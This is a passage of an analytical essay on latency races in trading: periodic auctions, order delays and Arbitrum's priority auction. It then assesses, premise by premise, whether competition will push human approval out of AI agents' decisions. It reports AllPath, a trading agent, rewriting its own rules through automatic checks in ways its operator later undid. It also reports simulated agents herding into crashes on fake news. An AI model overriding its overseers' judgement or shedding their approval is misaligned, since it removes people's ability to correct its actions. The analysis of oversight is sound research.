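Several European exchanges and trading platforms run batch auctions, usually called periodic auctions, alongside continuous trading. In April 2026 these auctions handled 13% of trading by value, compared with 52% for continuous trading on public order books, according to Virtu's *EU Market Structure Monthly* (2026). ESMA (2026), the European markets regulator, found that continuous trading declined between 2022 and 2025 while periodic auctions grew.

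This growth is weak evidence that Budish's reform is spreading, because most of these auctions don't set their own prices. ESMA's 2019 review, as Aldridge summarises it, found that 99.9% of the orders in them were pegged, meaning they took their prices from another market. About 80% traded at the midpoint between the best bid and ask on the continuous market. The auctions had become popular after the European Union limited trading in "dark" venues, which hide orders, so some traders may have wanted another place to trade without revealing much about their orders. ESMA identified limited advance information about orders as one of the auctions' four features, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on frequent batch auctions under MiFID II* (2019).

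Another of the four was that the auction price had to lie between the best bid and ask. This removes one of the two protections that batching offers. Suppose the bid and ask on the continuous market are still 99p and 101p when an auction takes place just after the news. Fast firms would bid 103p for a slow trader's shares, but the rule caps the price at 101p. The slow trader is safe only once the continuous market has moved, and it moves because firms there race to take or cancel stale offers. These auctions therefore shelter some orders from the race but depend on it continuing in the continuous market.

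ESMA responded that pegged orders could undermine price formation and that platforms should tell traders when an auction has started. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), the London platform Turquoise uses a different safeguard, holding auctions at random moments every few seconds, which makes it hard for a fast firm to time an order for the last few microseconds.

There is some evidence that these auctions still protect traders. *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints* links them to smaller losses from trading with better-informed or faster traders. It also finds that the effect of trading restrictions outweighed this benefit, leaving the market less liquid overall.

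### Holding orders back

IEX, an American stock exchange, delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. The delay does not protect an ordinary fixed-price offer, because it applies equally to the market maker's cancellation and the five snipers' orders. The six messages reach the matching engine in the same sequence as before, and the market maker still loses five races in six.

The delay does protect pegged orders, because IEX's computer changes their prices without waiting. Suppose an investor has an order on IEX to sell at the midpoint of the market, currently 100p. When the news arrives, offers on the other exchanges change and the midpoint rises to 103p. A sniper sends IEX an order to buy at 100p. While that order waits, IEX receives the new prices and raises the investor's price to 103p. The 350-microsecond delay is long enough for prices to arrive from nearby exchanges, even by cable.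 Like Europe's pegged auctions, though, the method works only while other exchanges supply fresh prices.

An exchange can protect ordinary offers by delaying only the orders that would take them. In 2019 Cboe, which runs several American exchanges, proposed delaying such orders by up to four milliseconds on its EDGA exchange. Cancellations would have gone through at once. In the running example, the market maker would win every race in which it reacted no more than four milliseconds after the snipers. The best microwave link between Chicago and New Jersey saved about that much time over ordinary cable, so a market maker could have relied on cable.

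But market makers could also use those four milliseconds against investors. Suppose a pension fund sends an order to buy 1,000 shares to each of three exchanges, and only the third has the delay. A market maker on the third exchange sees the purchases on the other two, guesses that a large buyer is active, and withdraws its offer before the fund's order gets through. The fund misses a price that was displayed when it decided to buy, even though it wasn't sniping anyone.

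The SEC rejected the proposal in February 2020 because Cboe had not shown that the delay avoided unfair discrimination between traders. Batch auctions don't raise this objection in the same form because they treat all traders alike. A one-sided delay requires the exchange to decide which traders deserve extra time, but it can't distinguish a sniper's order from a pension fund's.

### Selling the head start

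A priority auction keeps the first-arrival contest but lets traders bid for a head start instead of building faster systems. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) provides the best evidence. It studies Arbitrum, a blockchain, which is a public record of transactions that many computers share. Arbitrum processes transactions cheaply and then records them in batches on a larger blockchain, Ethereum. Until April 2025, the computer that orders Arbitrum's transactions, called a sequencer, ranked them purely by arrival time.

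Traders on Arbitrum race to exploit price differences between exchanges, much as traders do between the exchange data centres in New Jersey. Messages reach the sequencer over public networks with random delays, so a better connection helps less than inside an exchange's data centre. Traders instead send many copies of the same transaction, hoping that one arrives early. Failed copies still incur a fee and remain on the public record, so researchers can count them. Traditional exchanges don't publish comparable data on what each firm spends on racing.

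Capponi and Zhu model this as a contest in which a trader's chance of winning equals its share of all the copies sent. If six traders compete for a prize of £1,200, the traders spend £1,000 on copies in total and keep an average of about £33 each.

On 17 April 2025 Arbitrum introduced an auction called Timeboost. It works as follows:

- Traders submit secret bids for the next 60-second round. Bidding closes 15 seconds before the round starts.
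- The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.
- During the round, the sequencer delays everyone else's transactions by 200 milliseconds.
- The winner may let other traders use its fast lane for a fee.

The lead on sale is roughly equal to a person's reaction time.

Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with four other networks from two months before the launch to two months after it. They counted identical transactions from the same sender within two seconds as duplicates. Relative to the other networks, duplicates on Arbitrum fell by about 0.7 standard deviations, and its revenue from auctions and failed duplicates rose by about the same amount. In a second comparison, which used only Arbitrum and adjusted for trading activity and fees, duplicates fell by an estimated 36% to 44% and revenue rose by an estimated 81% to 136%.

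The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Only one network introduced the auction, the second comparison has no control group, and some of its estimates are only weakly significant. Some duplicates probably had nothing to do with racing.

The auction payments go to the treasury of the Arbitrum DAO, an organisation in which holders of Arbitrum's tokens vote on how to run the network. The treasury also receives part of the transaction fees, so it lost some income when traders sent fewer copies, but it gained more from bids than it lost.

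Selling priority reduces waste but doesn't stop sniping. In the running example, a head start long enough to win every race would be worth £1,200 an hour to any of the six firms, whether it used the lead to take others' offers or protect its own. The firms would bid against each other until nearly all of that went to the exchange. The half-spread would still be 1p, because a firm posting offers would either lose to the holder of the head start or have to buy the head start itself. Investors would gain only if the exchange passed the money on, for example by lowering their fees. Capponi and Zhu measured duplicates and revenue but did not test whether ordinary users paid less to trade.

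The auction also doesn't distribute the gains widely. One trader holds the fast lane at a time, and Capponi and Zhu cite Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025), who found that its use was concentrated. Traders without priority also failed more often in contested trades after the launch. In Capponi and Zhu's model, selling the same head start to several traders can reduce waste further when many compete.

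### Why exchanges may keep the race

Budish, Lee and Shim ask whether competition would lead exchanges to adopt batch auctions without being required to. In Budish's summary of their theory, American exchanges can all trade the same shares and traders can easily compare their prices, which forces trading fees down to about a hundredth of a cent per share for each side. Exchanges earn far more from colocation and fast connections, which together bring American stock exchanges over $1 billion a year.

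The theory predicts that the first exchange with batch auctions would win business and make a profit, even though traders prefer to trade where others do. Traders who are always looking for the best price would quickly find its narrower spreads. But rivals could copy it just as quickly. Once several exchanges offered batch auctions, competition would drive their trading fees down to nothing, and none of them could sell speed any longer.

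Suppose five exchanges each earn $200 million a year from speed. The first to change its rules would earn $500 million in a year, after which the others would copy it and all five would earn nothing. Within three years, the first exchange would be worse off than if it had kept the old rules. If all five expect this, they may all leave the rules alone without agreeing to. Budish and colleagues compare this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player holds back because it expects the others to retaliate.

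In this theory the exchanges might still switch, since keeping the race is only one possible outcome, but in practice few have. *Minimalist Market Design* reports that no major exchange had adopted frequent batch auctions. Cboe won the SEC's approval in 2021 to hold periodic auctions on BYX, one of its smaller exchanges, but planned to keep continuous trading there too. Indriawan and colleagues give another reason for exchanges to be reluctant. Exchanges charge by volume, and trading volume rose when Taiwan dropped its batch auctions, probably because snipers trade a lot.

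Each investor has little reason to press for change because racing costs most of them too little to notice. A handful of firms share the combined amount, so they have good reason to defend it.

Budish concludes that a regulator could require batch auctions, but that a smaller intervention might persuade one exchange to adopt them first. In the example above, if a regulator kept rivals from copying for three years, the first exchange to switch would earn $1.5 billion, more than it now earns from speed in seven years.

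### Control of the queue and a reason to change it

Each of these remedies depends on every competing message passing through a single point. An exchange can batch orders because nobody can reach an offer in its book by another route, and Arbitrum can sell a head start because one sequencer puts all the transactions in order. Batching on one exchange doesn't stop firms from racing on others where the same share trades continuously. A regulator can apply one rule to all the exchanges in its country, as the SEC did with risk checks for brokers, but firms also race between countries.

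Whoever controls the rules has little reason to end a speed race that makes them money. Trump Media could send presidential posts to everyone at the same moment, but then nobody would pay it for faster access. Exchanges are in a similar position because they sell colocation. Arbitrum's DAO did have a reason to act, since an auction would bring its treasury more than the fees on failed copies of transactions did.

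Because of that incentive, an exchange left to choose would also probably prefer a priority auction to batching. In the running example, the auction would give the exchange £1,200 an hour, while batching would leave that money with investors and end the exchange's sales of speed. Getting the money to investors would take a regulator with authority over every competing exchange, or an exchange that its customers own.

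## The argument from trading to AI agents, premise by premise

Writers on AI risk have drawn two lessons from high-frequency trading (HFT). The first is that automated systems can react to each other so fast that they cause a crash before anyone can step in. The second is that competition over speed pushes people out of decisions, because a firm or an army that waits for human approval loses to one that doesn't. The Flash Crash is good evidence for the first lesson but poor evidence for the second, since HFT firms had already stopped approving individual orders by then, and the crash didn't show why.

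### Who cites trading, and for what

Several published comparisons between trading and AI concern instability. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the Flash Crash to warn that errors tolerable in one system can compound across many. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns of a "flash war", in which a small AI mistake sets off rounds of retaliation before a person can intervene. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) makes the same comparison for autonomous weapons. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats trading as a precedent for gradually losing control of AI, because firms took years to hand trading over to programs and the market then collapsed in minutes.

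Two of these works also predict that competition will remove people from decision-making, but they don't cite trading as evidence. Hammond and colleagues expect AI systems that act autonomously and adapt to have an advantage over systems with humans in the loop. Hendrycks and colleagues expect companies to replace human managers with AI through a series of small steps that each look sensible, because refusing would put them at an immediate economic disadvantage.

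Gwern Branwen does connect trading with this pressure, in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen argues against trying to keep AI safe by letting it advise but not act, because an AI that only advises will lose customers to one that acts for itself, just as a trading program that waits for a person loses to one that doesn't. Branwen also attributes Knight Capital's accident to this pressure, on the grounds that HFT firms can't stay profitable with many people in their loops. The official findings on Knight don't support this. Its staff lacked a procedure for disconnecting the faulty system, and such a procedure would not have slowed its orders.

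Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, applies the comparison to war. The think tank where he works posted an early version of his argument, in which he used stock markets to warn against ceding control of battles to machines (CNAS, 2018). In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he describes an "arms race in speed" in which one state automates to react faster, its rivals feel less secure and automate too, and all of them end up with less control and no advantage.

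Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, draw both lessons from trading. They warn of crashes and expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which people's AI assistants bargain with one another at ever higher speeds to get better deals.

The argument about competitive pressure has four premises:

1. Removing human approval makes an actor faster.
2. Whoever acts first wins most of the prize.
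3. The winner can keep or extend its lead.
4. Whoever keeps people in the loop loses, so rivals remove them too.

If all four are true, human approval will disappear wherever rivals compete, and a few fast actors will collect most of the gains.

### What waiting for approval costs

Nobody could approve trading orders one by one and still win races. AI agents usually work far more slowly than trading programs, but their work takes longer to check. A reviewer has to read a contract or a piece of code before approving it, and may not get to it until the next day. Approval can delay an agent by minutes or days.

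Branwen explains the effect with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. As engineers speed up some steps of a process, the steps they leave alone take up a larger share of the total time. If a person causes half of a trading program's delay, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast. The table applies the rule to an agent whose work takes a person an hour to review.

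| Agent's working time | Total time with review | Speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 120 minutes | 2 times |
| 6 minutes | 66 minutes | 11 times |
| 36 seconds | 60.6 minutes | 101 times |

The review takes an hour in every row. It becomes a bigger obstacle only because the agent gets faster, so the temptation to drop it should grow as AI improves.

Something like this happened at a company that told its programmers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that they did so, and that the share of code changes they later undid did not rise. But human reviewers could not keep up. After the first human review, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to become part of the product. The share of changes reviewed by people fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The company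 later let AI approve some changes by itself.

A firm can avoid much of the delay and keep control by setting limits in advance, as trading firms do with caps on the size and price of orders. Tomašev and colleagues recommend this for AI agents because people often won't be able to oversee them in real time. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes trading firms as combining oversight at several speeds, from automatic limits that act within milliseconds to daily risk reviews and quarterly policy changes.

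Another option is to require human approval only for the riskiest actions. Hendrycks and colleagues care more about human approval of severe or escalatory attacks than of every minor military engagement. Some programmers seem to choose similarly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined public software projects that accept some changes without review. These projects skipped review for 69% of agent-written tests but only 25% of bug fixes, presumably because a bad test does less harm.

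These methods work only if somebody can specify the danger beforehand. A trading firm can express much of its risk in numbers, such as the price of an order or the total at stake. An agent that negotiates contracts or manages a project can do damage in ways that are harder to list.

*AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) offers a small test of what such limits miss. AllPath is a personal trading agent that invests simulated money at real market prices. Ordinary code caps the size of its orders, and each night a language model reviews the day and proposes changes to the agent's own trading rules. For two and a half weeks, every proposal needed the approval of the operator, who approved four and rejected two. For the next five weeks, changes took effect as soon as they passed automatic checks. The agent made 56 changes, and the checks blocked none. Nineteen of these changes were new rules, and the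 operator eventually took out 11 of them, typically after about eight days.

The checks confirmed that each change was allowed, for example that it didn't give the agent more authority. They weren't designed to judge whether the new rule was a good idea, and the operator often thought it wasn't. The two early rejections were both over a disagreement about the market. Zhang and Li studied how the system ran rather than how much it earned, so their work doesn't show whether the operator was right.

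The first premise is therefore sound. Dropping approval saves time, and it saves a larger share of the total time as agents improve. The better a firm can write down its judgement in advance, the less control it loses by dropping approval.

### When it pays to come first

On an exchange, the first order to arrive takes the offer, so speed can beat good judgement. *Fools Rush In* (2019) ran five standard trading programs on a simulated exchange. Researchers had long considered one of them, AA, the best. When the simulation accurately modelled each program's reaction time, a much simpler program, SHVR, beat AA in markets where supply and demand were balanced and didn't change.

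Most work has no such queue. A company that asks two suppliers for a design compares the designs, so a supplier that finishes an hour early with a worse one will usually lose. Even in trading, Quadrature earns billions from predictions that take hours or days to pay off. Scharre himself told the 80,000 Hours podcast that armies have generally gained more from working out how to use a technology than from getting it first.

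Speed can still improve quality by allowing more attempts. Suppose an agent needs six minutes for each attempt at a problem and succeeds 30% of the time, and a computer can check the answer. In 66 minutes it can make 11 attempts, which gives it a 98% chance of at least one success. If a person had to spend an hour approving each attempt, the agent would complete only one in that time. But this delay is a reason to remove human approval only when the attempts themselves could do harm. Otherwise the agent can make all 11 in private, and a person can approve the answer at the end.

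Negotiation raises the same issue, because an assistant can't exchange a thousand offers if its user has to approve each one. The user can, however, set a maximum price and let the assistant bargain below it. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which more capable AI assistants got better deals for their users. That is evidence that ability matters in a negotiation, but not that the faster of two equally able assistants would win.

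How much an agent gains from speed also depends on rules that people can change. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) argue in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* that making AI agents behave well requires attention to the markets they trade in as well as to the agents. An agent that learns from experience may start racing because an exchange rewards speed, even if nobody programmed it to race. It would have much less to gain from racing in a batch auction. Similarly, a buyer who takes the first acceptable bid creates a race, which the buyer could avoid by comparing all the bids that arrive by Friday noon. Inverso and colleagues argue for this position without testing it on real agents, but it fits the evidence from trading, where the race comes from how exchanges rank orders.

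The second premise is therefore a claim about particular contests. AI can make a participant faster in any of them, but it doesn't by itself turn a contest decided by quality into one decided by speed.

### Whether the winner can stay ahead

Trading gives the third premise little support. Firms kept their speed leads only while they kept paying for them, and they soon had little more speed to gain because signals can't travel faster than light.

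AI may not have a comparable limit, in which case trading is too mild a precedent. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. They think the first state to achieve this might keep its advantage for years or indefinitely.

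Suppose one developer automates its research a year before its rival, and automation makes each of them progress ten times as fast. In the first year, the leader makes ten years' worth of progress at the old pace and the rival makes one, so the leader is nine years' worth ahead. After that they move at the same pace, so the gap stays at nine and the rival reaches each new level about 11 months after the leader. The head start has become far more valuable, but for it to grow, each advance would have to speed up the next one, or the leader would have to use its head start to hold the rival back.

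Hendrycks and colleagues call thorough human review a final backstop, but one that limits machines to human speed. In this example, a developer that insisted on such review would give up most of the tenfold gain. The argument from speed is probably most worrying here, because a developer delayed by months could lose years' worth of progress.

Hendrycks and colleagues also give reasons why a leader might not stay ahead. They expect rival states to sabotage a project that threatens to dominate them. They point out that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War but Germany made better use of tanks in the Second. An AI might design a new missile defence system quickly, but the country would still need the factories to build it.

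Most organisations that use AI agents don't develop them. If an insurance company lets its agents make decisions without human approval and saves a day on every claim, it gets a one-off gain that its competitors can copy by buying the same agents. Any lead that builds on itself is more likely to belong to the company that supplies the agents, much as exchanges can earn money from speed whichever trading firm wins the race.

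An organisation that uses agents might gain a lead through learning. Branwen argues that an AI that acts learns more than one that only advises, because it can choose which experiences to learn from. AllPath revised itself more often without approval, making about 11 changes a week compared with fewer than two before. But the operator later removed more than half of the rules AllPath had added, so it isn't clear how much of this was learning.

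### Whether slower rivals have to follow

As the fourth premise predicts, no HFT firm has people approving individual orders. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) extends the prediction to company boards. It argues that human oversight will last only while people are at least competitive with machines at a task, and that this condition also applies to the task of monitoring the machines.

However, many HFT firms in Stockholm stayed in business without ever trying to match the fastest. This objection is limited because the slower firms also let programs send their orders. They show that a slow machine can survive among fast ones, but not whether a person could.

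Large investors are a better example. Portfolio managers still decide which shares to buy, and brokers still negotiate some large trades in person, because neither group was competing to take stale quotes. The race costs large investors too little per trade to put any of them out of business. People disappeared from particular jobs, such as updating quotes, but the organisations that employed them often carried on with people in other roles.

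AI agents may follow the same pattern. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) predicts that most financial institutions will choose "bounded autonomy", in which agents analyse information and prepare orders but don't start large trades by themselves. Competition could prove this forecast wrong, but it comes from an industry that already has experience with the effects of fast trading.

Organisations can also drop human approval when there is no race. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 code changes that AI agents had submitted to popular public software projects. About 84% showed no sign of human review, and 61% showed no review of any kind, though maintainers may have read some of them without leaving a comment. Maintainers seldom have a rival who would gain by accepting a change first, but they have more code to read than time to read it. *Regulating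 AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can also be expensive enough to cancel the benefit of using an agent.

In these cases the pressure comes from what firms gain by replacing people, not by outrunning other machines. This affects how the pressure might end. A firm in a race has to keep up with its fastest rival, but a firm that is short of reviewers can hire more, build better checking tools or save review for the riskiest work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that human-written changes had kept a steady rate of review, while agents' changes got less review but were catching up, a trend that would be surprising in a race.

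People can also lose control while formally remaining in the loop. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI weakens the skills overseers need. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about officers who click "accept, accept, accept" because events are moving too fast for them. Keeping such approvers would slow an organisation down and add little safety, which would make it easier to justify removing them.

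Scharre points out that a financial regulator can make all competitors accept the same safeguard, such as an automatic pause in trading, but no authority can do this to rival armies. Businesses that use AI agents within one country are closer to trading firms, and a common rule could stop them from undercutting one another on safety. They would still bear the cost of the reviewers' time.

### Who pays for a mistake

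The four premises leave out the cost of errors, and trading is unusual in this respect. A trader who buys the wrong shares can't cancel the purchase, but can usually sell them within minutes and knows at once what the mistake cost. The firm pays most of that cost and has to stop trading if it runs out of capital. Knight's accident mostly fit this pattern, although other investors also traded at distorted prices.

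An agent's mistake may be irreversible and may harm people who had no part in the decision. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work once an agent has taken an irreversible action. Chin distinguishes harms that stay mostly among those involved in an activity from harms that spill over to outsiders, and the spillovers make the incentives worse.

Suppose a job pays £100 if the work is right and nothing if it is wrong, and each mistake does £500 of damage. An agent working alone makes a mistake in 10% of jobs. A human reviewer costs £15 a job and reduces that to 2%. The table shows what a firm earns per job on average, depending on who pays for the damage and whether the firm is racing a rival that doesn't use reviewers.

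| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| No race, firm pays for damage | £40 | £73 |
| No race, outsiders pay | £90 | £83 |
| Race, firm pays for damage | £40 | Loses the job |
| Race, outsiders pay | £90 | Loses the job |

When the damage from mistakes is counted, a reviewed job is worth £33 more than an unreviewed one, whoever pays for that damage. But the firm keeps its reviewer only in the first row. In the second row, it drops the reviewer even without competition over speed, because doing so saves it £15 and someone else bears the damage from the extra mistakes.

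Higher stakes can protect human approval if the firm has to pay for its mistakes. If each mistake did more than £900 of damage, an unreviewed job would lose money on average, so the firm wouldn't want to win that race. This protection fails when the damage exceeds everything the firm owns, because the firm can't pay the rest.

Errors may also be correlated. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) notes that trading algorithms behave more alike than people do, because most react similarly to the same public information. Agents built on the same AI model could share its faults and make the same mistake at many companies on the same day. The total damage could then exceed any one company's capital.

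In war, as Grey and Segerie observe, the harm would be violence rather than lost money. A slow human decision can be enormously valuable there. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to involve so few. States know about such cases, which gives them a strong reason to keep people in charge of their most dangerous weapons, but they also know that a rival might not do the same.

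### Which premises carry the conclusion

The prediction that competition will remove people depends mainly on the second premise, that acting first wins most of the prize. If that premise is false, a slower firm that keeps its reviewers can still win on quality, and the fourth premise loses its main support. Firms may still drop human approval because it is expensive, especially where outsiders bear the losses from mistakes, but trading's speed races are not evidence for that.

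The prediction that gains will stay concentrated also depends on the third premise. In trading, people stopped approving orders almost everywhere, and six firms won most of the London races. But not all of the industry's early leaders kept their lead, and some of the largest profits of recent years went to firms that hardly raced. The case for a lasting winner in AI depends on whether AI systems can speed up their own development, which cannot be determined from what trading firms did with cables and radio towers.

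## Which AI tasks resemble a latency race

The argument about AI agents depends on the premise that whoever acts first wins the prize. This is true of some tasks but not others. Five questions help tell the two kinds apart, and in a race for a stale quote the answer to all five is yes.

- Is there one prize that several actors want? Only one trader can buy a given block of 1,000 shares at a stale price. If there is enough for everyone, nobody has to hurry.
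- Does the first to act take it? A customer who compares several offers may choose a later one.
- Is a correct action easy to recognise? A program can tell at once that 101p is too little for a share worth 103p. When the right choice is harder to recognise, acting quickly causes more mistakes, and a person's judgement is more likely to be worth the wait.
- Does the chance recur often? Frequent races let a firm spread the cost of a faster system over many wins.
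- Does anyone control the order of actions? Whoever does can end the race by changing the rules. Where nobody does, the competitors have to agree on limits themselves.

### Trading on blockchains

Traders on blockchains also race for price differences, but how much speed matters depends on how each blockchain orders transactions. Arbitrum processed them in order of arrival until it began auctioning a head start. On Ethereum, as Aldridge explains, pending transactions wait in a public pool, and every 12 seconds a specialised operator called a block builder chooses which ones to process and in what order, so arriving a microsecond earlier gains little by itself. The advantage goes to whoever can influence the builder's choice, or to the builder, who may add its own trades.

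Suppose a trading pool holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000, and sets its price so that the product of the two amounts is always 100 million. A customer sends $10,000 and expects 90.9 tokens. The builder spends $10,000 first and gets those 90.9 tokens, leaving the customer with 75.8. The builder then sells its tokens back to the pool for $11,803. Ignoring fees, the builder has made $1,803, and the customer has 17% fewer tokens than expected. Traders call this a sandwich attack, and faster software would not have protected the customer.

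Ethereum collects orders over an interval, as a batch auction does, but each trade's price still depends on its place in the sequence. Aldridge describes proposals to fill all trades in a block at one price, which would make this attack unprofitable.

Most cryptocurrency trading takes place on centralised exchanges, which keep order books like those of stock exchanges. In *A Truckload of Satoshis*, Nemmi, La Morgia and colleagues (2026) looked for traders on these exchanges who swapped one coin for another through a third because it was cheaper than trading directly. They had no records of who made each trade, so they matched pairs of trades by amount and timing. On Binance, the largest exchange, they found about 402 million likely cases between 2017 and 2023. The gap between the two trades shrank to ten milliseconds or less, and the profit per case fell.

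Those trades made about $31.2 million in total, or roughly eight cents each after fees. Paying a person to spend a minute checking each trade would cost more than that, so human approval would be too expensive even if nobody were racing.

### AI agents at retail brokers

Robinhood, an American broker with about 29 million customers, began letting them connect their own AI agents to dedicated trading accounts in May 2026. More than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts by late September, when Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its app. A customer picks a language model and tells it in plain English what to do, such as buy $200 of a carmaker's shares. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood's own figure counts how often agents used its tools. Each account's agents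 used them about 200 times a day on average, probably mostly to request prices and other information.

These agents trade in a market full of latency races but are far too slow to win them. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that multi-step reasoning is too slow for decisions that a firm must make in microseconds. A model that needs one second to decide takes more than 300,000 times as long as the fastest response in Frankfurt. It could still choose a strategy for a simpler, faster program to carry out, and the review describes similar combinations.

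Speed may matter more when language models compete with one another. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a trading simulation that gives better prices to models that respond sooner. Using less precise arithmetic made the models faster and raised daily returns by up to 26.5%. Past a certain point, the models made so many bad trades that the extra speed no longer helped. Because the simulation's rules reward speed, the result is better evidence about how to balance speed and accuracy than about what speed would earn on a real exchange.

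By default, Robinhood customers must approve each trade, but they can turn that setting off. They will have a reason to do so when Robinhood introduces "Loops", standing instructions that an agent can carry out overnight. A customer who has to wake up to approve a trade gets little benefit from an agent that works while they sleep. This reason for turning approval off is convenience, and it would exist even if the customer had no faster rivals.

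In June 2026, seven members of the US Congress sent the SEC 13 questions about AI agents at retail brokers (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether the SEC had evaluated the risk of herding, in which agents trained on similar data buy or sell the same things at the same time. They also asked about limits on order size, procedures for approving trades, and agents that act on false rumours.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, studied herding and false news together. They gave three language models a holding in one company and then a fake headline, and all three sold everything they held. They then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made the same decisions. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run. In a separate test without a fake headline, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash like the one in 2010 from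 9.2% to 17.3%.

The trading pause that American exchanges use for large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. Automatic halts that froze orders without consulting the language model, and firm loss limits outside the model, removed both effects. Real customers give their agents different instructions and hold different shares, so their agents may act less alike than the simulated ones. But the safeguards that worked resembled those that trading firms already use, and none required a person to approve each order.

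Herding can also create a race. An agent that wants to sell 100 shares on an ordinary day has no particular rival. If 400 agents try to sell the same shares after the same headline, the first sellers get the best prices, and an agent that waits for its owner's approval sells near the end. If the headline is false, though, the delay can save the owner money by allowing time to discover the hoax and keep the shares.

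### Shopping agents and the first offer

AI agents that buy ordinary goods and services may also reward sellers for speed. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market simulated at Microsoft in which AI agents represented both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one.

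The agents strongly preferred the first offer they received. The table shows five models' results from *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's own summary of the study.

| Model acting for the customer | Chose first offer | Chose second offer | Chose third offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
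| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate in the study, choosing a contractor's first offer 60% of the time. All these percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 purchases. An agent choosing at random would take the first offer about five times in 15, but in about 3% of such tests it would do so at least nine times, as GPT-4.1 did. The evidence is therefore weaker for that model than for the others.

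Bansal and colleagues conclude that responding first gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage and that speed can outweigh quality. The first claim is better supported than the second. Their tests of bias used three identical businesses, so an agent that accepted the first offer probably gave up nothing, and a sensible person might do the same. Showing that speed can outweigh quality would require a test in which the later offers were better.

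Another part of the study suggests that the quality of offers still mattered. When the market gave agents well-matched businesses so they didn't have to search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than choosing at random among businesses that met every requirement. An agent that always took the first suitable offer would do no better than random, unless cheaper businesses also replied sooner. These agents therefore probably compared prices at some stage, perhaps by asking about them before receiving formal offers.

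A marketplace might remove the preference for the first offer by holding all offers for ten seconds and then showing them together in random order, much like a batch auction. Bansal and colleagues didn't test this, but some of their other results suggest it would help. When the leading models received a list of search results all at once, the order of the list made little difference to their choices. But Qwen3-4B favoured the last business on the list, so a marketplace would still need to shuffle the offers.

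Other experiments already avoid races of this kind. In one simulated market in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), an agent that several others contact in the same round gets all their messages together. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) had AI merchants bid for customers over about 79 rounds, and pricing skill mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 won almost the same share of sales, 67.8% and 66.6%, but Opus 4.6 made 65% more profit because it earned $2.22 a sale, compared with $1.37 for Opus 4.5.

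Training can also make an agent less hasty. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained seller agent dealt only with the buyer whose opening bid was slightly higher than the others, and missed a buyer with a much larger budget. After training, the agent tested all three buyers before choosing. The untrained agent chose by the size of the opening bids, not their order of arrival, but looking at every option first would also help an agent that favored the earliest bid.

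But waiting for too many offers could do harm. When Microsoft raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers using Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 1,800 to 600. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may handle long lists better. *The Evolution of Digital Search* (2026), which draws on the same project, stresses that small changes in how a platform presents options can alter the outcome.

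A shopper can stop the race more easily than an investor on an exchange can. The shopper can tell an agent to wait for three offers, and usually loses nothing by waiting ten seconds. The marketplace may have less reason to help if it earns money by selling businesses a faster connection.

Competing for scarce goods is closer to racing for a stale quote. If 10,000 agents want the last 100 tickets to a concert, an agent that stops to compare options will probably miss out. Aldridge points out that the new technical standards for AI commerce cover how agents reach a seller, pay and identify themselves, but not who gets an item that many of them want. A seller that uses first come, first served will create a race, which it could avoid by holding a lottery.

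### Finding and patching software flaws

When someone discovers a flaw in widely used software, attackers try to exploit it before defenders can fix it. On any one computer, the side that acts first usually wins. AI can speed up both sides, since an agent that finds a flaw can help write either an attack or a patch.

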